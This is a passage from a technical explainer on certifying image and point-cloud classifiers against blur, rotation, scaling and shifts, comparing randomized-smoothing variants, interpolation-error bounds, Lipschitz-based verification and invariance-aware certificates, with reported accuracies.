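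Certified accuracy declines slowly as the blur increases beyond the level for which Li and colleagues chose the noise. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 63.6% at α = 16 to 52.6% at α = 28, and on ImageNet from 51.6% at α = 36 to 48.8% at α = 44.

Exponential noise on the blur also works together with Gaussian noise on other parameters. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against a blur of up to α = 10 combined with a shift in position of up to 10 pixels and changes of up to 20% in brightness and contrast. Accuracy under attack was 47.4%, so the gap is much wider than for blur alone. If d is the combined size of the other changes, measured in standard deviations of their noise, the required vote share is

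p > 1 − e^(−λα)(1 − Φ(d)),

before the correction for contrast. For the blur alone, the noise in this test would require a vote share of 93%. With the other changes and the correction, the requirement is about 99%.

Blur in photographs usually comes from movement or poor focus, and its weights are not Gaussian. The certificate doesn't cover such blur, but training on Gaussian blur may still help. Li and colleagues tested the model for combined changes on the strongest blurs in the two corruption benchmarks.

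| Blur | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, smoothed | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 34.6% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 33.0% |
| Defocus | 49.0% | 75.6% | 14.0% | 25.6% |
| Motion | 54.8% | 70.2% | 14.2% | 11.4% |
| Zoom | 52.6% | 75.2% | 21.4% | 20.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the protection extends to every kind of blur. On ImageNet, it extends to defocus blur, which spreads light in all directions as Gaussian blur does, but not to motion or zoom blur, which smear the image along lines.

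### Why no spread of blurs makes the guarantee constant

No random blur keeps the same distribution after an attack, whereas a uniformly random hue does. For any blur noise the classifier uses, 99% of draws fall below some level. If an attacker blurs the image by more than that level, the total blur always exceeds it. The total variation distance between the distributions of total blur with and without the attack is then at least 0.99, so the distributional certificate allows a loss of at least 99 percentage points.

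For exponential noise the total variation is 1 − e^(−λα), so an average shift of one standard deviation can lower accuracy by 63 points, compared with 45 for folded Gaussian noise and 29 for uniform noise. This reverses the order found for per-input certificates at high vote shares, much as uniform noise overtook Gaussian noise for brightness. Exponential noise puts most of its draws near zero, where an attack removes them. This matters less for a per-input certificate when the vote share is high, because few draws fail to begin with.

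Wider noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly, but from a lower starting point. With a mean of 20 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at α = 16 is only 4.4 points below the accuracy without an attack, compared with 12.6 points with a mean of 5, but both accuracies are lower. As the noise widens further, every wave fades and only the picture's average colour remains. More blur doesn't change the average colour, so a classifier that used nothing else would have a constant guarantee but could recognize very little. Wide noise on the colour balance was less destructive because it left one channel intact.

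### What blur leaves in place

Each wave in a picture has a contrast and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. Gaussian blur does not change the phase, because the factor exp(−2π²ω²α) is always positive. A classifier that received only the phases would therefore return the same label after any amount of Gaussian blur. It would need no random draws, and neither does a classifier that removes a colour shift by scaling each colour channel to a peak of 1.

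The phases contain much of what makes a picture recognizable. *Modelling local phase of images and textures* (2018) includes an example in which randomizing the phases visibly damages the image. *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) cites several methods that use phase to recognize blurred faces and textures.

Rounding makes the exact invariance hard to use. At α = 36, a wave that repeats every 5 pixels keeps less than a trillionth of its contrast, and about 87% of the waves in a digital picture are at least that fine. In a file with 256 levels per colour, rounding errors are much larger than what is left of these waves, so the errors determine their phases. Camera noise has the same effect, and an attacker could produce it with changes too faint to see. A classifier that ignores contrast cannot distinguish the phases that survive the blur from those set by rounding, noise or an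 attacker.

It could use only the coarse waves, whose phases survive. But stronger blur leaves fewer coarse waves, so the designer would have to choose a maximum blur in advance, and the guarantee would be constant only up to that limit. Measuring the phases in small patches, as some recognition methods do, loses the exact invariance even without rounding. *Modelling local phase of images and textures* notes that symmetric blurs of this type preserve the phases of the whole image but distort local phases.

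Other blurs can change even the phases of the whole image. When a camera moves steadily during the exposure, each pixel becomes an equally weighted average along a short line, which multiplies some waves by a negative factor. If the line is 10 pixels long, stripes across it that repeat every 5 to 10 pixels swap light and dark. *Phase-only Image Based Kernel Estimation for Single-image Blind Deblurring* (2018) uses this. Keeping only the phases of a motion-blurred photograph produces an image with two main copies of the scene, separated by the length of the blur.

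## Rotating and scaling images: when transformations do not combine exactly

Unlike a blur, a rotation can be undone, and a full turn returns a picture to its original position. If a picture had a colour at every point of an endless plane, the angles of two rotations about the same centre would add. Drawing the smoothing angle uniformly from the full circle would then make the guarantee constant, as with hue, because the classifier would receive the same distribution of pictures after any rotation by an attacker.

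The first step of this argument fails for digital images. Rotating an image twice by 15° gives almost the same result as rotating it once by 30°, but the proof requires the two results to be identical.

Scaling would have no constant guarantee even on ideal images. Scale factors combine by multiplication, as gamma factors do, and range from zero to infinity, so no probability distribution can be uniform over all of them.

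### Where the error comes from

To rotate an image, software finds the point in the old image that each pixel of the new image came from. That point usually lies between four pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the most common method, takes a weighted average of the four, with more weight on the nearer ones. A second rotation averages these values again.

The row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where 1 is white, shows the effect. A shift by half a pixel spreads the white over two pixels, with 0.5 in each. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas one shift by a whole pixel would have kept a single 1. With just one white pixel, the two results already differ by 0.61 in the ℓ2 norm.

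Rotating a square image also cuts off its corners, and rotating it back does not restore them. Fischer et al. and Li et al. both avoid this problem by blacking out everything outside a centred circle, which leaves only the interpolation error. Even the largest such circle excludes 21% of the image.

Even a tiny error in how rotations combine ruins the total variation argument. As the random angle varies over a full turn, the rotated copies of an image trace a closed curve in the space of images. If an attacker has already rotated the image, its copies trace another curve very close to the first. Unless the curves meet, the total variation distance between the two distributions of copies is 1, and the bound allows accuracy to fall to zero. A base classifier could in principle tell the two sets of copies apart by the extra blur from the second rotation.

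Interpolation error also makes it harder to certify an image that someone may already have altered. If rotations combined exactly, a certificate covering rotations of up to 10° from an image already turned by 5° would include the original. With interpolation, turning the image back by 5° doesn't exactly restore the original, so the certificate may not cover it.

### Quarter turns and whole-pixel shifts

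Quarter turns of a square image do combine exactly. With the centre at zero and the pixels at odd coordinates, a quarter turn moves the pixel at (3, 1) to (−1, 3), where there is also a pixel. No interpolation is needed, and the turns by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group. Smoothing with a uniform draw from these four therefore gives a constant guarantee against quarter turns. The classifier can also process all four versions and average the results, which avoids sampling error. The guarantee does not cover other angles, such as 10°.

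A quarter turn is exact because it only rearranges pixels, so adding 90° to a rotation does not change the size of its interpolation error. A limit on the error for attacks of up to 45° in either direction therefore holds for attacks of any angle.

Shifts by whole pixels also combine exactly if the pixels that leave on one side come back in on the other. Drawing uniformly from all such shifts would again make the guarantee constant. Li and colleagues instead fill the gap left by a shift with a mirror image of the picture's edge. They treat these shifts as additive too, but whether they are depends on how the software mirrors the edge. With the usual method, shifting the row 1, 2, 3, 4 right by one pixel gives 2, 1, 2, 3, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 3, 2 rather than the original row.

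### A second vote that absorbs the error

Fischer and colleagues keep the random angles and put a second vote inside the first, the method that Muravev and Petiushko later borrowed for rounding errors in gamma correction. Write T_γ(x) for the image x after an interpolated rotation by γ, and suppose that the error

T_β(T_γ(x)) − T_(β+γ)(x)

never has an ℓ2 norm above some limit E. After the attacker has turned the image by γ and the classifier has turned it again by a random β, the result then lies within E of T_(β+γ)(x), the image that a single rotation would have produced. If the inner vote, over pixel noise, has a certified radius of at least E at that image, the error cannot change its label. For the outer vote over the angles, rotations therefore behave as if they were additive, and the usual Gaussian radius applies.

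If the limit E fails for a fraction ρ of the random angles, the outer vote share drops by ρ, and the certified angle becomes σΦ⁻¹(p − ρ).

The inner vote has to reach 97% on CIFAR-10, with E = 0.55 and pixel noise of σ = 0.3, and 99.3% on ImageNet, with E = 1.35 and σ = 0.55. The method is slow. With 50 angles and 15,000 noisy copies of each, a single CIFAR-10 image takes 750,000 passes through the network. Fischer and colleagues blur the images slightly before classifying them, because most of the interpolation error is in the fine detail.

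### Heuristic, distributional and individual guarantees

The simplest version of the defence ignores the interpolation error and has no inner vote, so it gives no guarantee. Fischer and colleagues found that it still works well in practice, even with ordinary networks. They tried 100 random angles within 30° for each image and kept the worst. This attack cut an unsmoothed network's accuracy to 26% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. On the same attacked images, the vote over random angles reached 85% and 76%. The attack seems to have targeted the unsmoothed network, so one aimed at the vote might lower its accuracy further.

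The next guarantee, which Fischer and colleagues call distributional, covers the worst angle for each image, unlike the bound of Kumar and colleagues, which covers average shifts. Fischer and colleagues check the guarantee on a test set in advance and expect the resulting accuracy to hold for new images from the same source. The limit E can come from the training images, in which case it also holds for most new images, or from each test image separately, which gives a smaller limit but certifies only the test set.

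| Dataset | Source of the limit | E | Random angles | Certified to 10° | Certified to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Training images | 0.45 | 200 | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Training images | 0.55 | 50 | 28% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Each test image | 0.34 on average | 50 | 30% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Training images | 1.35 | 50 | 12% | 6% |
| ImageNet | Each test image | 0.86 on average | 200 | 29% | 16% |

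These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which Fischer and colleagues issued after finding a bug in their program. The ImageNet certificates hold only against attackers who pick their angles at random. Finding the largest error over all of an attacker's angles took too long for large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error among a few random angles.

Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the small number of angles. In the second row of the table, the random angles have a standard deviation of 30°, so certifying 30° requires an outer vote share of 84%. With 50 angles, this allows at most one dissenting vote. Using 200 angles raised the certified accuracy from 19% to 25%.

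The individual guarantee is the strongest. The classifier receives only the rotated image, and the certificate has to show that the unseen original would get the same label. For every pixel of the received image, the program finds the region of the original it could have come from, then calculates a range for each original pixel. In one example, where the angle was known to be between 23° and 26°, the program narrowed a pixel's value to between 0.73 and 1. The program then computes E for all originals within these ranges. On MNIST digits attacked with rotations of up to 10°, the classifier was right for 82% of the images and could certify 81%, at about 25 seconds per image. The ranges can be wide, which makes E large. Fischer and colleagues report this guarantee only for MNIST.

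### How rotation could get a constant guarantee

The guarantee weakens as the attacker's angle grows because the outer angles come from a Gaussian. But the two votes would also work with outer angles drawn uniformly from the full circle. Suppose the inner vote returns label A with a radius of at least E for a share q of all angles. After any rotation by the attacker, the total angle is still uniform, so the inner vote still returns A for a share of at least q − ρ. If that share is more than one half, label A wins whatever angle the attacker chose. Gaussian angles with a standard deviation of 30° would instead require a share of 84% for a 30° attack and 95% for a 50° attack.

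The limit E must then hold for every rotation angle. On MNIST, Fischer and colleagues' limit of 0.45 already covers attacks of up to 90° in either direction. Since the error repeats every 90°, the same limit should cover all angles, with only a small change in ρ.

As with hue, drawing uniformly loses information, in this case about orientation. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the two digits would produce nearly the same distribution of images, and a classifier's average accuracy on them could hardly exceed 50%. Fischer and colleagues use Gaussian angles in all their main results, so accuracy with uniform angles remains to be measured.

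### Checking the angles instead of drawing them

Li and colleagues removed the random angles altogether. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the pixels of the image it receives and takes one vote, exactly as in the original method for pixel noise. Rotation enters only in the proof:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles from the range to be certified, and rotate the clean image by each of them.
2. Take a vote over pixel noise for each rotated image. Every vote has to return the same label, and each one gives a certified radius. Let R be the smallest.
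3. Find a number M such that the image at any angle in the range lies within ℓ2 distance M of at least one of the N rotated images.
4. If M < R, every possible rotated image lies inside a certified ball, so its label is the same.

M is hard to find because there are infinitely many angles between two neighbouring sampled angles. Li and colleagues sample a second, much finer set of angles between each pair of neighbours and measure how far the image at each fine angle is from the images at the two neighbours. These measurements need no passes through the network.

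A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, which bounds the squared distance in the remaining gaps. Across a gap of width h, it is at most the average of its values at the two ends plus Lh/2. Li and colleagues add the full Lh, which is safe but slightly looser. They calculate L directly from the image. L is large for images with strong contrasts far from the centre, where pixels move fastest.

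On CIFAR-10, they used 556 angles with 200 fine steps between neighbours. Finding M took less than two seconds per image, and M can be reused for any network. Without the second level, the same precision would have needed votes at about 111,000 angles. To save more time, they stop each vote as soon as its radius is certain to exceed M, and stop processing an image at the first angle that fails.

With this method, nobody has to choose a smoothing distribution for the angles, because there isn't one. A 30° rotation is not "further away" than a 10° rotation, as it is with Gaussian angles. It only adds more angles at which the image has to pass. What remains is the choice of pixel noise, which matters a great deal on ImageNet:

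| Pixel noise σ | Rotation, no attack | Rotation, certified to ±30° | Scaling, no attack | Scaling, certified to ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.50 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
| 1.00 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

Too little noise makes R smaller than M, and too much obscures the image. Even the best setting lowers ordinary accuracy by 28 points for rotation, compared with about two for brightness.

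### What the certificates achieved by 2021

At ±30°, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images. The distributional method of Fischer and colleagues had reached 22% and 16%, though the ImageNet figure held only against random attacks. The results differ partly because E measures the error from two successive interpolations, which the designer can do little to reduce, whereas M shrinks as more angles are added. Training also contributed, since the CIFAR-10 network that Fischer and colleagues used for their results with a limit from training images was only 56% accurate before smoothing.

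Li and colleagues' advantage is limited because their proof starts from the clean image. The proof can establish accuracy on a test set, but it cannot show that an image from an unknown source has kept its original label.

The table compares their certified accuracy with the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks.

| Dataset and permitted change | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
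|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±30% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

On ImageNet, smoothing against rotation or scaling alone gives a proof but hardly any extra robustness. Under attack, the smoothed network is about as accurate as the undefended one for rotation and 13 points less accurate for scaling. Li and colleagues explain that a single rotation or rescaling is too weak an attack for the benefit of smoothing to outweigh how much it reduces accuracy. When the attacker can both rotate the image and change its brightness by up to 20%, the undefended network's accuracy falls to 21.2%, while the smoothed network has 36.8% accuracy under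 attack and 26.8% certified accuracy.

The method can also allow for an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely. If the pixels may change by a further 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm, the condition becomes M + 0.05 < R. For rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20%, this stricter condition lowers certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 61.4% to 55.2%. The allowance is smaller than the error from rounding a CIFAR-10 image to 256 levels, which is typically about 0.06.

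### A network that imitates the transformation

Li and colleagues' approach requires a new calculation of L for each transformation. *GSmooth* replaces this with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate the transformation. It has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the parameter θ, F₂ encodes the image x, and H turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed image. Because the parameter enters by addition, the surrogate comes close to being additive.

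It would be exactly additive if transforming an image with ξ always moved its code F₂ by the same amount as adding ξ to the parameter. In practice there is a mismatch, and extra noise on the summed codes covers it. If σ₁ is the noise on the parameter, σ₂ the noise on the codes, and D the largest mismatch per unit of ξ, the certified radius is

R = Φ⁻¹(p) / √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

With no mismatch, this is the usual σ₁Φ⁻¹(p). When the two terms under the root are equal, the radius is 29% smaller.

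*GSmooth*, the general method, does slightly worse on rotation and scaling than the specialized method of Li and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65.6% of images for rotations of up to 10°, compared with 70.6% for the specialized method, and 54.3% for scaling by up to 30%, compared with 58.8%. But *GSmooth* also covers transformations for which nobody has a usable formula. It certified 44.6% of CIFAR-10 images for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. No earlier method in its comparison could certify any of these.

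The certificate also requires that D be the true maximum over all permitted parameters and that the surrogate stay within a known distance of the real transformation. The radius shrinks in proportion to that distance. For a neural network, both conditions are hard to prove because a search can miss the worst case.

### Following the vote share along a path

*General Lipschitz* also aims for a general method, but for transformations that combine exactly. It follows the vote share of the correct label as the attacker's parameter moves away from its starting value, rather than comparing two distributions. At each point, it looks for the base classifier whose vote share would fall fastest. This gives a limit on the slope, and adding up these limits along the path bounds the total drop in vote share. The label is safe as long as the vote share cannot have dropped to one half. For Gaussian noise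 and an additive transformation, the result is again σΦ⁻¹(p).

A computer can estimate the slopes numerically when no formula exists, as is the case for many combinations of transformations. This takes a few seconds to a few minutes and is needed only once for each network and transformation. The estimates have numerical errors, but according to the paper these are small with enough samples.

On ImageNet, *General Lipschitz* certified 49% of images for shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, compared with 45% for *GSmooth* and 28% for Li and colleagues' method. The 28% is partly due to the test using only 1,000 random copies per image. Li and colleagues had used 100,000 copies and certified 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels. With brightness changes of up to 0.2 added to the 56-pixel shifts, *General Lipschitz* still certified 46%, and Li and colleagues' method 2%. Only 9% of images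 had a certificate for shifts of 25 pixels combined with contrast changes of 20%, because the correct label often received less than half the votes.

The paper does not cover rotation and scaling with interpolation. Its method requires a rule that gives the combined parameter of two transformations, and the paper leaves transformations without such a rule for future work.

### Certificates without random copies

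Newer work on geometric changes often avoids smoothing. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, want to verify networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. They rule out smoothing because its certificates always have some probability of being wrong. Their tool, Super-DeepG, builds on the 2019 method DeepG and certifies an ordinary network without voting.

For each pixel, the tool computes two straight lines that enclose its value over a range of angles:

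1. Calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles and fit a line just below these values.
2. Between the samples, the true value may dip below the line. Use a Lipschitz constant to limit how far, and lower the line by that amount. Fit a line above the values in the same way.
3. Pass the resulting band for every pixel through the network, layer by layer, to get upper and lower limits for the score of each class.
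4. The label is certain if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others.

Like Li and colleagues' method, DeepG combines sampled angles with a limit on what can happen between them, but its bands get wider as they pass through the network's layers. In Li and colleagues' tests, DeepG certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images at ±10° but only 10.6% at ±30°, and it could not handle ImageNet.

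A faster tool can also be more precise, because it can split the range of angles into more pieces, which makes the bands narrower. Super-DeepG replaces DeepG's slow step-by-step optimization with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate in parallel, which makes it up to 526 times as fast. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues report significant results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, using networks that were not specially trained to resist rotation.

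When a camera on a car or an aircraft swings sideways, a square sign in the picture becomes a trapezium. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to such changes of viewpoint, using homographies, which are mappings between two views of a flat surface. Unlike a rotation of the picture in its own plane, a homography divides by the distance to the surface, so near parts grow more than far ones. Durand and colleagues derive how each pixel's value depends on the camera's position and angle. They enclose that value in several line segments instead of one, because several follow its strong curve more closely.

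They report running times up to 89% better than an earlier method of this kind and bounds up to 7% tighter. They found weaknesses to small camera movements in networks from a public verification competition and in a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible. The method assumes the scene is mostly flat and nothing blocks the view as the camera moves. The scene need not be flat if the camera only rotates in place.

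*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers networks that control a system from camera images in which several objects may each move differently, so a single angle cannot describe the change. If three objects each had their own angle, and a verifier split each angle's range into 100 pieces, it would have to check a million combinations.

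## Point clouds: classifiers invariant by design

A point cloud describes an object by a list of points on its surface, each with two or three coordinates. Laser scanners on self-driving cars produce point clouds, and a program can also sample them from a CAD model, a digital design of an object. Rotating a cloud multiplies every point's coordinates by the same matrix, and shifting it adds the same vector to each point. The points don't have to fall on a pixel grid, so rotating them avoids the interpolation that causes errors in rotated images, as Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022) note in *3DeformRS*. Two rotations in a row equal a single rotation, apart from rounding error.

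The angles of two successive rotations add up only if both rotations have the same axis. Chu, Li and Li (2022) point out in *TPC* that turning an object by 10° about the x-axis and then by 10° about the y-axis differs from turning it by 20° about the axis halfway between them. But rotations in three dimensions still form a group, and so do shifts. Reorderings of the list of points form a third group, and they don't change the object.

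For hue, the random draw made the guarantee constant even though the base classifier could respond differently to every hue. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, instead use a base classifier that already ignores rotations and shifts, so the random noise only has to handle other changes.

### An invariant base classifier

Their classifiers first move each cloud into a standard position. They subtract the average of all the points, which removes any shift. Then they rotate the cloud so that the direction in which its points spread out least lies along the first axis, the direction with the next smallest spread lies along the second, and so on. Every rotated or shifted copy of a cloud is thus turned into the same cloud, called its canonical form.

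Each direction of spread is still ambiguous because it can point either way. An aeroplane's longest direction, for example, may point towards its nose or its tail. Three directions with two choices each give eight versions of the point cloud, so the classifier runs a neural network on all eight and averages the scores. If two directions have practically the same spread, their order is also unclear, and the classifier averages over 48 versions. The network is either PointNet or DGCNN, two common designs that ignore the order of the points. PointNet processes each point separately and then keeps only the largest value of each feature.

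Half of the eight versions are mirror images, so this classifier cannot distinguish a left shoe from a right one. A third model in the paper uses only the versions that a rotation can produce.

An invariant classifier has a constant guarantee against rotations and shifts without voting over random copies. Moving individual points can still fool it, and the standard position may help an attacker. For example, the points on a square table top spread equally in two directions, so a slight change to one edge can rotate the directions of spread by a large angle. Voting over noisy copies protects against such changes.

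### Why the noise has to be round

The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and takes a vote. The usual radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p) applies, and the ℓ2 norm now runs over all the coordinates of all the points. But noise could also destroy the invariance, since an invariant base classifier does not guarantee an invariant smoothed one. Schuchardt and Günnemann's Theorem 1 shows that it survives if the noise is equally strong in all directions:

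1. Someone turns the cloud X by a rotation R, and the classifier adds the noise E. The base classifier receives RX + E.
2. This equals R(X + R⁻¹E), which is the original cloud plus noise turned backwards, with R then applied to everything.
3. Noise of equal strength in all directions looks the same from every angle, so R⁻¹E has the same distribution as E.
4. The base classifier therefore receives an ordinary noisy copy of the original cloud, turned by R. It ignores the turn, so every label keeps its probability.

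The same argument works for a shift because the shift and the noise add, and for a reordering because every point gets noise from the same distribution.

Noise that is stronger vertically than horizontally would invalidate the third step. It would mainly blur the height of a standing chair, but the width of the same chair lying on its side. Uniform noise on each coordinate also invalidates it, because the noise fills a cube, and a cube looks different after most rotations.

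### The orbit-based certificate

Suppose the vote gives the cloud X a label with a certified radius r, and some rotation or shift brings an altered cloud X′ to within r of X. The moved version of X′ lies inside the certified ball, so it has X's label. Since the smoothed classifier is invariant to rotations and shifts, X′ also has that label, however far it was from X before the move.

The certificate thus covers the orbit of every cloud in the ball (Schuchardt and Günnemann's Theorem 2). The argument works for any certified set and any invariant classifier, but smoothing was the only available way to get a certified set for rotation-invariant networks.

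For shifts, the best move is to subtract the average displacement. If Δ lists the displacement of every point, the label is safe as long as

‖Δ − average of Δ‖ < r.

For a cloud of 1,000 points, σ = 0.1 and a vote share of 99% give a radius of 0.23. Moving every point by 0.1 in the same direction produces a perturbation with norm √1000 × 0.1 = 3.16, nearly 14 times the radius, but the norm falls to zero once the average movement is removed. If each point also moves by 0.005 in its own direction, and these individual movements average to zero, a norm of 0.16 remains and the certificate still holds. With individual movements of 0.01, the norm is 0.32 and the certificate fails.

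Finding the rotation that brings X′ closest to X is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which a standard decomposition of a small matrix (3 × 3 for three-dimensional clouds) solves directly. If shifts are also allowed, one centres both clouds first. For reorderings, the Hungarian algorithm finds, in reasonable time, the pairing of points between the two clouds that minimises the total squared distance.

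No efficient exact method handles all three at once. But any alignment that brings X′ to within r of X proves that the certificate covers X′, so a poor alignment can miss a valid certificate but can't produce a false one. The search is only needed to check a particular altered cloud, and the guarantee for the whole region holds without it.

### The worst invariant classifier

The ordinary radius holds even for the worst possible base classifier, whose region for label A is a half-space. No rotation-invariant classifier has such a region, so the radius may be smaller than necessary for invariant classifiers. Schuchardt and Günnemann therefore looked for the worst classifier among the invariant ones. They call the resulting certificate tight because no stronger guarantee follows from the vote share and the invariance alone.

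An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit. It is therefore enough to replace each noisy cloud by its canonical form and apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to the distribution of these forms. The ratio of new to old probability then compares entire orbits. For a noisy cloud Z and rotation invariance, the calculation uses

β_X(Z) = average over all rotations R of exp(⟨RZ, X⟩/σ²),

where ⟨RZ, X⟩ multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the products. This average is large if some rotation lines Z up with X. The worst classifier returns label A wherever β_X′(Z)/β_X(Z) lies below a threshold, which is set so that A gets its observed vote share on the clean cloud (Theorem 3).

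For shifts, the tight certificate is the same as the orbit-based one. One part of the noise moves the cloud's average position, and an independent part moves the points relative to that average. The first part doesn't affect an invariant classifier's output. The second is ordinary Gaussian noise, for which the half-space is again the worst case.

For rotations, the tight certificate is strictly stronger unless the attack is a pure rotation. In an extreme example, an attacker enlarges a flat cloud that is almost a single point, with norm 0.01. There is no rotation to undo, so with noise of σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 80%, the orbit-based certificate reaches only the ordinary radius of 0.42, while the tight one reaches 0.73.

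Only two numbers matter here: how far the noisy cloud extends along the direction of the attack, and how far it extends along that direction after a quarter turn. Turning the cloud moves this pair of numbers in a circle around zero, so an invariant region has to be a disc rather than a half-space, whose boundary is a straight line. A disc that holds 80% of the noise has a radius of 0.90, and the attacker has to move the centre of the noise by 0.73 before half the noise falls outside the disc.

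Real point clouds are much larger than the noise. The handwritten digits in Schuchardt and Günnemann's tests have an average norm of 10.67. For an attack that enlarges such a digit, the disc has a radius of about 10.67, while the noise has a standard deviation of perhaps 0.1. At the scale of the noise, the edge of the disc is nearly straight, so little of the advantage remains.

### Digits and CAD models

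Schuchardt and Günnemann tested both certificates on two datasets. The first, ModelNet40, contains 12,311 CAD models of objects in 40 categories. For the second, they turned the bright pixels of MNIST digits into flat point clouds and merged the digits 6 and 9 into one class. Each cloud had 1,024 points and fitted into a sphere of radius 1.

The main test used noise with σ = 0.1. The points of each test cloud were moved at random by a total norm of 0.1, and the cloud was then rotated by up to 10°. The test measured the share of clouds whose label was correct and provably unchanged. This share fell close to zero at 2° with the ordinary certificate but stayed almost constant with the invariance-aware certificates. Further tests with rotations of up to 90° showed the same pattern.

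Rotating a flat cloud by the angle θ moves it by 2 sin(θ/2) times its norm. For a digit of average size, this distance explains why the ordinary certificate fails so early.

| Rotation | Distance from the original | Vote share needed, ordinary | Vote share needed, orbit-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.10 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5° | 0.14 | 91% | 84% |
| 1° | 0.21 | 98% | 84% |
| 2° | 0.39 | 99.994% | 84% |

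The tests used 10,000 noisy copies per cloud. Even a unanimous vote over that many copies proves only that the winning class has a share of at least 99.93%, which is too low for the ordinary certificate at 2° on a typical digit, however good the network.

In this test, the orbit-based certificate could certify every altered cloud that the tight one could. The tight certificate also takes longer to compute, about 0.05 seconds for two-dimensional clouds and 6.3 seconds for three-dimensional ones, while the ordinary certificate and the one for shifts take less than a millisecond.

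Adding shift invariance to rotation invariance helped. When an attacker enlarged the digits and the noise had σ = 0.2, rotation invariance alone certified nothing beyond a norm of about 0.62, but with both invariances some digits were still certified at 0.8. Enlarging a cloud that is not centred on the origin also moves its average position, and shift invariance removes that part of the change.

Apart from rotations and shifts, the guarantee covers only small changes. A perturbation of norm 0.1, spread evenly over 1,024 points, moves each point by 0.003 on an object of radius 1. With 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.1, the largest possible certified radius is 0.32, or 0.01 per point. More noise would raise this limit, but Schuchardt and Günnemann concentrated on σ of 0.25 or less, where the models were still at least 50% accurate.

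Newer methods try to widen this part of the guarantee. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) splits each ModelNet40 cloud into 32 smaller clouds of 128 points according to the frequencies in its shape. It reports higher robustness than Gaussian smoothing at every perturbation size tested. However, the Gaussian baseline used σ = 0.5, twice the noise that Schuchardt and Günnemann considered practical, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

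It is less clear whether building symmetry into a network also helps against changes that no symmetry covers. Schuchardt and Günnemann cite earlier work in which shift invariance made image classifiers less robust. By contrast, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that layers whose output changes predictably when the input is rotated or rescaled made image networks more accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without training on attacked images. In their theory, the dangerous perturbations are still those that leave the orbit. Their robustness bounds rely on estimates of how sharply a network's output varies, so they are not certificates.

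### Smoothing over the rotation instead

One can also smooth a classifier that is not invariant under rotation by drawing random rotations, as with images. Chu and colleagues did this with a PointNet trained on rotated 64-point clouds from ModelNet40. For rotations about one fixed axis, the angles add, so they used Gaussian noise on the angle and the usual certified radius. They used another method for rotations about any axis.

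| Rotation | Largest angle | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About one fixed axis | 20° | 84.2% |
| About one fixed axis | 60° | 83.8% |
| About one fixed axis | 180° | 81.3% |
| About any axis | 5° | 78.5% |
| About any axis | 10° | 69.2% |
| About any axis | 15° | 55.5% |

With a fixed axis, certified accuracy falls by only three points between 20° and a half turn, which covers every possible angle. The remaining decline may come from the formula, which treats angles as points on an endless line. For noise with a standard deviation of 180°, the formula certifies a half turn only if the vote share exceeds 84%. Wrapped around the circle, such noise is almost uniform, and a half turn changes the probability of any event by at most 0.9 percentage points, so a vote share of 51% would be enough.

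Pérez and colleagues use uniform noise for rotation angles, but with the certificate for an interval. For noise from −180° to 180° and a vote share of 90%, that certificate gives a radius of 144°. The hue argument shows that, with the same noise, the guarantee covers every angle once one label has a majority. Their PointNet, trained on random rotations about the same axis, reached an average certified radius of 2.64 radians (151°) on ModelNet40, so the true guarantee was probably constant for many of the clouds.

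The drawback of lacking built-in invariance is even clearer for shifts. The same PointNet had an average certified radius of only 0.07 for shifts, although subtracting the points' average position before classification would have removed every shift. Pérez and colleagues conclude that point cloud networks are vulnerable even to changes that leave the object's shape intact. Chu and colleagues did not test shifts because the usual preprocessing removes them.

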